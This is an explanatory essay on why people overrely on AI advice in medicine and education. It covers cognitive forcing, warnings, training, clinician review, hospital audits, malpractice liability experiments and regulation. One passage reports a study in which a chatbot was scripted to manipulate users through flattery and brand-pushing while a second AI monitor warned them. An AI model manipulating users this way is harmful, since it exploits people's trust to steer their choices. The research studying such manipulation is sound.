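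| Finding the main source of carbohydrate | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI on meals where its advice was misleading. Overall accuracy did not detectably change, because people also used less of the good advice. Judging from the averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. If these effects stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also note that forcing reduced reliance on correct predictions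 as well as incorrect ones.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ones that showed the AI's suggestion immediately. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they trusted and liked least.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by "need for cognition", a trait that reflects how much people enjoy hard thinking. Forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% among high scorers. Among low scorers it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. The researchers warn that forcing may mostly help people who already do well. But on the meals where the AI was wrong, forcing improved low scorers' ability to find the carbohydrate almost as much as high scorers', so this evidence of inequality is weak. It was also the high scorers who trusted and liked forcing less than the ordinary designs.

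### Forcing with chatbots

A meal-planning aid that gives one suggestion is a long way from a chatbot, and forcing has a poorer record with language models.

Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) in which 400 people got advice from a language model on law-school logic problems and on estimating quantities in images. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and some saw advice that implied the answer but left them to work it out. Each approach reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but people generally became no better at telling when to rely on the model, and some became more confident after relying on it badly.

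*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested a warning system with 150 people who planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to manipulate them, for instance by flattering them or pushing a brand. A second AI model monitored the conversation and could warn users during it. People followed the manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time without warnings and 53.7% of the time with a plain warning. Those who also had to write a response to the warning did not do detectably better than people who saw no warning.

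The researchers suggest that writing a reply used up attention people needed to judge the chatbot's message, but they didn't measure attention. With only 30 people in each group, they could also have missed a moderate benefit. The recommendations were manipulative rather than factually wrong, so a doctor checking a diagnosis might respond differently. The paper also cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which forcing failed to counter the influence of a biased AI.

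The results on answering first are mixed too. Xu and colleagues found only weak evidence that it made doctors less deferential, and Cau and Spano's participants still moved too close to the AI's predictions after making their own. Committing to an answer may also make people too attached to it. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) had 186 medical students choose between two diagnoses, then showed them an argument for the other one, attributed to ChatGPT. The students switched only about 15% of the time and gave the advice about half as much weight as people usually give advice in similar experiments.

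In practice, the main obstacle may be time. A doctor who asks 20 questions a day would spend ten minutes on 30-second waits, even if none of the answers were doubtful. The title of *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of what ophthalmologists think of remedies for anchoring, suggests that lack of time is a likely objection. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that language models play in decisions, cites studies in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians.

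Buçinca and colleagues proposed using cognitive forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. They suggested choosing those cases based on the AI's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition. This would save time, but it would again require a model that gives reliable estimates of its own uncertainty.

### Questions that make people check less

An extra step doesn't necessarily make people think harder about the answer. Many chatbots now ask a question or two before they reply, which ought to improve the reply, but Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that these questions made users less alert.

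The 180 participants each used a chatbot for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a dinner. Each decision came with written requirements, and two of the three chatbot replies broke one of them. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. This group felt better understood and was more satisfied, but spent less time reviewing the replies and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones.

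They were also more likely to accept a mistake if it concerned something the chatbot had asked about. In one task, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the chatbot could ask whether she wanted to install it herself. A reply that respected her choice but missed the deadline would be such a mistake. A clinician might run a similar risk if a chatbot asked whether the patient could swallow tablets and then recommended the right form of the drug at the wrong dose.

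Feeling involved may be enough to produce this effect. *If I Had All the Time in the World* cites research by Solomon in which people who believed they had customised a recommendation system were more likely to follow it, whether or not it was accurate.

### What warnings change

Many chatbots display a general warning because it is easy to add. In Kıyak and colleagues' trial, half of the students saw the words "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for students who saw no warning.

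This doesn't show that warnings fail to prevent overreliance. The researchers had written each case to fit both diagnoses, so neither answer was clearly wrong. The students also switched only 15% of the time, which left little for a warning to reduce. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students' trust in ChatGPT was already about as low as it could go.

A warning can also lower trust in AI without protecting people from its errors. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025), who tried to discredit AI as a source before people read false information it had generated. People's general trust in AI fell, but the false information influenced their reasoning about as much as before. A student could therefore say in a survey that she distrusts chatbots and still believe a wrong answer from one.

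Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, got better results in three experiments. Participants played doctors who decided whether tissue samples showed a fictitious disease by checking whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI gave recommendations but was systematically wrong about some samples.

In one experiment, 175 university students heard that the AI was "80% correct", that it was "20% wrong", or nothing about its accuracy. The "20% wrong" description was more effective at stopping students from following wrong recommendations. It also made them less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later classified samples without the AI. In another experiment, a general warning about errors and bias reduced this repetition of mistakes. Even so, people with the AI made more errors than people who worked alone.

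These warnings may have worked because the task was to compare two colours, so anyone who looked at the sample could see that the AI was wrong. Looking harder wouldn't have settled Kıyak and colleagues' ambiguous cases. Most medical questions are harder than a colour comparison, and a warning gives people a reason to check the AI's answer without the knowledge they need to do so.

More specific warnings seem more promising. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023; also described by Blanchard and colleagues) gave people short descriptions of where an AI tended to fail. In all three tasks tested, people became better at detecting the AI's errors and deciding when to rely on it. A hospital could write such descriptions for its own tools, but it would first have to measure where they fail, and do so again whenever the model changed.

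### Does training work?

AI courses can teach general literacy, which covers how models work, how to write prompts and why answers can be wrong. They can also train learners to catch errors, by giving them AI answers with mistakes to find and then showing them what they missed. These are different skills, since a doctor can know that chatbots misquote guidelines and still fail to notice when one does.

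Everyone in Qazi and colleagues' first trial took a 20-hour course, which NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls an AI literacy programme. With no untrained group for comparison, we can't tell from the 14 points that physicians lost to wrong advice whether the training helped. The course prevented almost half of the harm if untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, but none if they would also have lost 14.

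To test whether training reduces overreliance, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give some in each group correct advice and others wrong advice. The effect of training on overreliance is the difference between how much wrong advice harms the decisions of trained and untrained physicians. The groups given correct advice are just as important, because a course that made physicians suspicious of all advice would look successful in a trial that gave only wrong advice.

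Such comparisons are rare. Only one of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list used training as its intervention, and it taught management consultants how to write prompts.

Research on diagnostic errors from before chatbots gives some idea of what to expect from training. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020) describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about common errors of judgment were more accurate in diagnosing written cases designed to provoke those errors. In another study, medical students who had learned cognitive forcing strategies made as many diagnostic errors as before. Emergency medicine residents said they knew more about such strategies after a simulation and a lecture, but this does not show that they made fewer errors.

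*AI Watchdog* found a similar gap. Participants who were briefed on manipulative tactics before using the chatbot reported more of its manipulative messages than the other groups did, though the difference could be due to chance. They followed its recommendations about as often as people without a briefing.

Shaw and Nave's experiment comes closest to testing whether practice helps. Feedback combined with payments made people reject more of the chatbot's wrong answers, but nobody tested whether they stayed more careful once both stopped. A medical school would need to know that before building a course around such practice.

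Surveys can show which students are more careful, but not whether teaching would make the others more careful. In Ren's experiment, students who rated their AI literacy higher accepted less of the wrong advice, and more frequent AI users accepted more of it. But students were rating their own ability to evaluate AI answers, and those who rated themselves highly may just have been better at reasoning.

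A 2026 survey of 404 education students in the Basque Country measured self-regulation, or how well students organise themselves, persevere and reflect on their work. Students who persevered and learned from their mistakes were less likely to rely on AI uncritically, while those with clearer goals tended to trust its answers more. The University of the Basque Country's *Self-regulation is key to lowering overconfidence in Artificial Intelligence* describes overconfidence as largely depending on self-regulation, but the survey found only correlations, which can't establish that. Heavy reliance on AI could weaken perseverance, or students who enjoy their subject might both persevere more and want to do more of the work themselves. The link with clear goals is plausible, since a student who knows exactly what she wants to finish may welcome anything that helps her finish it faster.

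### Systems that hold back the answer

A system can also make people think by not giving them a recommendation. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, an experiment from 2022, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of AI only flagged features of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

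This worked because participants made unbiased decisions without the AI. A doctor who doesn't know the diagnosis would lose more if the system withheld its suggestion. Explanations alone may also suit some people better than others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work in which people with a high need for cognition benefited more from explanations without recommendations.

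Students have more reason to accept a system that withholds answers, since they are supposed to learn how to find them. Tutoring modes therefore give hints or ask questions instead of solving the problem. This could give a student a more accurate view of her own ability by making her struggle where she doesn't understand, but it could also inflate that view if she reaches the right answer after five hints and remembers it as her own work.

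Bastani and colleagues' experiment in Turkey, one of the few to have measured this, supports the second possibility. The chatbot that gave only hints protected students' learning, but the students still overrated their test results. Protecting learning and correcting overconfidence therefore seem to be separate problems.

In *Enhancing self-directed learning with custom GPT AI facilitation among medical students*, a randomised trial, students who used a customised ChatGPT tutor called LearnGuide had better critical thinking scores after 12 weeks, and the improvement lasted at least two more weeks. They also reported being more absorbed in their work. These results don't show whether the students knew how much they had learned.

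Such trials would fill the gap if researchers also asked students to predict their scores before a test without AI, as Ballotti did. They could then compare the predictions with the actual scores for students who had used a hint-only tutor, an ordinary chatbot or no AI.

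## Who should catch the errors: users, institutions or the law?

Reflection, warnings and training all rely on the person using the AI to catch errors. In medicine that person is usually a clinician. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), published in the BMJ. But Toro-Tobon and his co-authors consider this oversight flawed. They and other critics want developers, hospitals or the law to take on more of the responsibility.

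### The case for clinician review, and against it

Medical Protection (2025), an organisation that defends doctors and dentists in legal disputes, says a clinician should sign off because professional judgment may draw on things about the patient that the AI doesn't know. In an international survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients also thought that the specialist performing an endoscopy should oversee the AI. Unlike an audit a month later, a clinician's review happens before treatment, so it can protect the patient being treated.

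In Toro-Tobon's example, an endocrinologist scans a patient's thyroid and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the AI's result, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision and justify it to the patient, and she could be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right. Toro-Tobon argues that relying on her to catch the AI's errors shifts responsibility for its safety from its developers to doctors who are already short of time.

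Some faults in an AI tool are invisible to a doctor looking at one patient. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) cites law professor Nicholson Price's example of an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays. It worked well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise features of that hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. Even a careful radiologist would have struggled to discover this from a single X-ray, yet AHRQ, in its brief on diagnostic teams, expects the clinician to have reviewed the AI's safety, validity and reliability.

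Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a more constructive proposal, which lists four things a clinician needs for review to work: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Many clinicians lack at least one of these. Pakenham-Walsh (2026) quotes a Lancet article by Abulibdeh and colleagues, which says that constant human review is unrealistic in many poorer countries, where each clinician has very many patients.

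These arguments show that clinicians' review isn't enough, but not that it's useless. The clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected the other half. Price goes further, proposing that regulators eventually test AI systems as tools that work with little clinician oversight. This proposal fits the JAMA argument that a doctor's review will lower accuracy once the AI is good enough, but it would require much better evidence from real patients.

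### Checks that a hospital can run

A hospital sees thousands of AI outputs, so it can measure error rates that no single doctor could. It needs to measure them separately for each task. Suppose an AI writes 900 summaries, of which 2% contain errors, and recommends 100 drug doses, of which 20% are wrong. Its overall error rate is 3.8%, but a doctor who relied on that figure when prescribing would be badly overconfident.

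Price suggests that experts audit random samples of outputs. This is a good way to find common problems. If they check 400 outputs and the true error rate is 5%, they will usually find between 12 and 28 errors. If the rate doubles after a software update, they should find about 40 and notice the change. But audits are poor at finding rare fatal errors, because an error that occurs once in 1,000 outputs has about a two-in-three chance of not appearing in a sample of 400.

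A hospital could also ask for a second opinion whenever a doctor and the AI disagree. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the doctor was right 80% of the time and the AI 90%. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 26 of every 100 cases. If a second doctor, also right 80% of the time and with independent errors, settled those 26, overall accuracy would be about 93%, compared with 90% from always accepting the AI's answer. The second doctor would have to review only about a quarter of the cases.

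This check would miss the two cases in which the first doctor and the AI were both wrong. It could also do harm if the two doctors tended to make the same mistakes, because the second would then side with the first against a more accurate AI. The first doctor also has to record her answer before she sees the AI's, because if she had already adopted its answer, no disagreement would appear. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* recommends recording disagreements for quality review, which would at least show hospitals which side was usually right.

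Few hospitals seem to do any of this systematically. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) draws on accounts from 21 experts of how hospitals look after their AI tools. Nearly all knew that a tool's accuracy can decline, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner or its mix of patients changes, but most monitoring was improvised. An informatics chief at a major academic hospital said the hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier, then started with yearly checks. Another participant had worked at an institution where a laboratory computer system produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher happened to notice.

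The interviewees came largely from academic medicine, so smaller hospitals with fewer specialists may do even less. Most of their examples were about prediction tools rather than chatbots. Chatbots may be harder to monitor because someone has to read their answers to check whether they are right.

Lack of money and staff is only part of the explanation. Owens and colleagues point out that institutions can sometimes avoid liability for harms they didn't know about. A hospital that measures its AI's error rate may find a problem it then has to fix or defend in court.

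### What evidence comes from real clinics

Some deployed systems have improved care. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a report for a meeting hosted by the AMA, describes AI support for reading stroke scans at 26 British hospitals. The rate of thrombectomy, which removes a clot from a blood vessel, doubled, and patients left hospital in better condition. In urgent care, AI assistance reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. But about 60% of clinical AI pilots never reach lasting use, so published successes may not be typical.

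None of these figures measures whether clinicians caught the AI's mistakes. Treatment errors could fall by 13% because doctors reviewed the advice carefully, or because they accepted nearly all of it and most of it was good.

No field study appears to have measured how often clinicians accept a language model's wrong advice in routine care, and no trial appears to have tested whether audits or second opinions prevent harm from such advice. The closest evidence is the older study of electrocardiogram machines, in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the machines' false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation. Hospitals therefore have very little evidence from practice to help them choose between relying on doctors' vigilance and paying for other checks, and must decide mainly from experiments and reasoning.

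### What mock juries hold against doctors

The law may push doctors to accept AI advice. In the Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (November 2026) reported that doctors who overrule an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. The main study behind the story, by Bernstein and colleagues, appeared in NEJM AI in June 2025.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented cases against a radiologist, who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest that turned out to be lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One didn't mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist had used an AI that had either found the abnormality or missed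 it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate.

| Version of the brain-bleed case | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew how often its all-clears were wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the cancer case, 79% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so the differences came from what jurors heard about the AI.

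Some of that difference may be reasonable. A radiologist who receives a warning, whether from software or a colleague, has more reason to look again than one who doesn't. How much more depends on how often the software raises false alarms, and jurors were more lenient when they knew its error rate. A hospital that monitors its AI could therefore give its doctors evidence for their defence, although the same evidence might expose the hospital to liability.

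Two other experiments come closer to the treatment advice that doctors seek from chatbots. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked US adults to judge a doctor who consulted an AI about chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States in 2023 and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

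| Dose given | AI's advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German physicians | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | High dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| High | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| High | Standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In every group, the same treatment got a higher average rating when the AI had recommended it, though some of the differences in Germany could be due to chance. Rejecting the AI's advice in order to give an unusual dose always got the lowest rating. When the AI itself recommended the unusual dose, Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting its advice.

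They emphasise that the US pattern held up over time, but it became much weaker. The AI's support added 1.2 points to the rating of either dose in 2020 and only 0.4 in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI as they got used to it, or the two samples may have differed in other ways.

In all of these studies, individuals judged short written cases, without the opposing expert witnesses or the jury discussion of a real trial. Few malpractice suits reach a jury, though lawyers settle the others partly by guessing what a jury would decide. Real cases involving AI are still too rare to show whether real juries behave the same way.

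### Deferring without believing

A doctor can have good legal reasons to follow an AI that she knows is probably wrong. Suppose an AI flags a possible brain bleed on 1,000 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and she is right about 980 of them. If she overrules the AI every time, she misses 20 bleeds. If all 20 patients sued and real juries decided as the mock juries did, she would lose about 15 cases, compared with 11 without the AI.

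She could avoid most of those suits by ordering another scan for everyone. That would mean 980 unnecessary scans, but the patients and their insurers would bear most of the cost. Fifty extra scans may well be worthwhile to find one brain bleed, but 50 biopsies probably wouldn't be worthwhile to find one thyroid lump that would never have caused symptoms.

This radiologist knows that 98% of these warnings are false, so she isn't overconfident in the AI. Showing her a better confidence score or teaching her about automation bias wouldn't change what she stands to lose by ignoring a warning. Some deference to AI in hospitals could therefore be self-protection, which experiments with invented patients can't detect because nobody can sue the participants.

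Having radiologists read the scan before they see the AI's result may reduce this pressure. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues gave 282 mock jurors the brain-bleed case again, in the version where the AI found the bleed and the radiologist overruled it. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when he had read it first without the AI and then again with it. AJMC (2026) notes that it isn't known whether this would also help when the AI misses something. Answering before seeing the AI's advice has had mixed effects on accuracy, so the extra reading might protect the doctor in court more than it protects the patient.

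### Who should pay for an AI's mistakes

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to move more of the legal risk away from doctors. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes the association's October framework, which divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, which make one party cover another's legal costs.

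In November, the association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite proper use (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform. Under its proposal, hospitals and others that require doctors to use a product would be responsible for the harm its errors cause.

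The AMA represents doctors, who would benefit from such protection from liability, but a case in Alabama supports its complaint. After a patient died, a lawsuit blamed the death on a tool used to screen for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A company can thus use the promise of clinician review to protect itself, even if the clinician could not have found the error.

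Hospitals generally want developers to monitor how their own systems perform. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes new monitoring duties that are not based on a product's risk.

A liability shield that protected doctors who followed the AI but not those who overruled it would give them even more reason to defer to it. If the shield covered both choices, doctors could act on their own judgment, but they would also have less to lose by not reviewing the AI's advice. Making developers and hospitals pay for errors they could have prevented would give them a reason to look for those errors, which many now lack.

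### What the rules require

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires companies to supply high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware that they may trust the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to understand what the system can and can't do. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, adds that they need the authority and technical means to switch it off.

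The wording calls for awareness, which is a weak remedy. A hospital could show its staff a slide about automation bias and still see them accept as many wrong answers as before, as happened with several warnings that researchers have tested. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives human oversight as a key example of a requirement that ordinary compliance tests can't easily check. A test with deliberately planted errors would be more informative because it would measure how many the overseers caught.

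An amendment has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including some used in education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

US rules also rely on clinicians to catch errors. Under FDA guidance on decision support, as quoted by The Regulatory Review in January 2026, software should let clinicians "review the basis for each recommendation and apply their own judgment". That is sensible where they have the time and knowledge to do so, but they may still miss errors. The FDA is considering a new framework for AI-enabled devices, but the agency oversees only software that counts as a medical device. Toro-Tobon notes that the generative AI used in primary care is often general-purpose and unregulated, so a doctor who consults an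 ordinary chatbot may be the only safeguard.

### Bans and unaided exams in schools

Schools can restrict AI more easily than hospitals can. In September 2026, Education Week reported that the two largest US school districts had announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

A ban could stop students from having a chatbot do their practice problems in class, which is what seems to have harmed learning in the Turkish experiment. But it doesn't teach them to recognise a wrong answer, and they can still use chatbots at home. Students who first use AI seriously after leaving school might trust it too much or too little. It is too early to know which, and neither district will find out unless someone tests the students' judgment of AI answers.

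Exams without AI show teachers what students can do alone, and could show the students too. But the Turkish students took a closed-book test and still misjudged how they had done. A school could ask students to predict their marks before the exam, as Ballotti did, so that those who had mistaken the chatbot's work for their own would find out.

A student who predicted her mark perfectly might still believe whatever a chatbot told her. To test for this, an exam would have to include right and wrong AI answers, and give marks for accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones.
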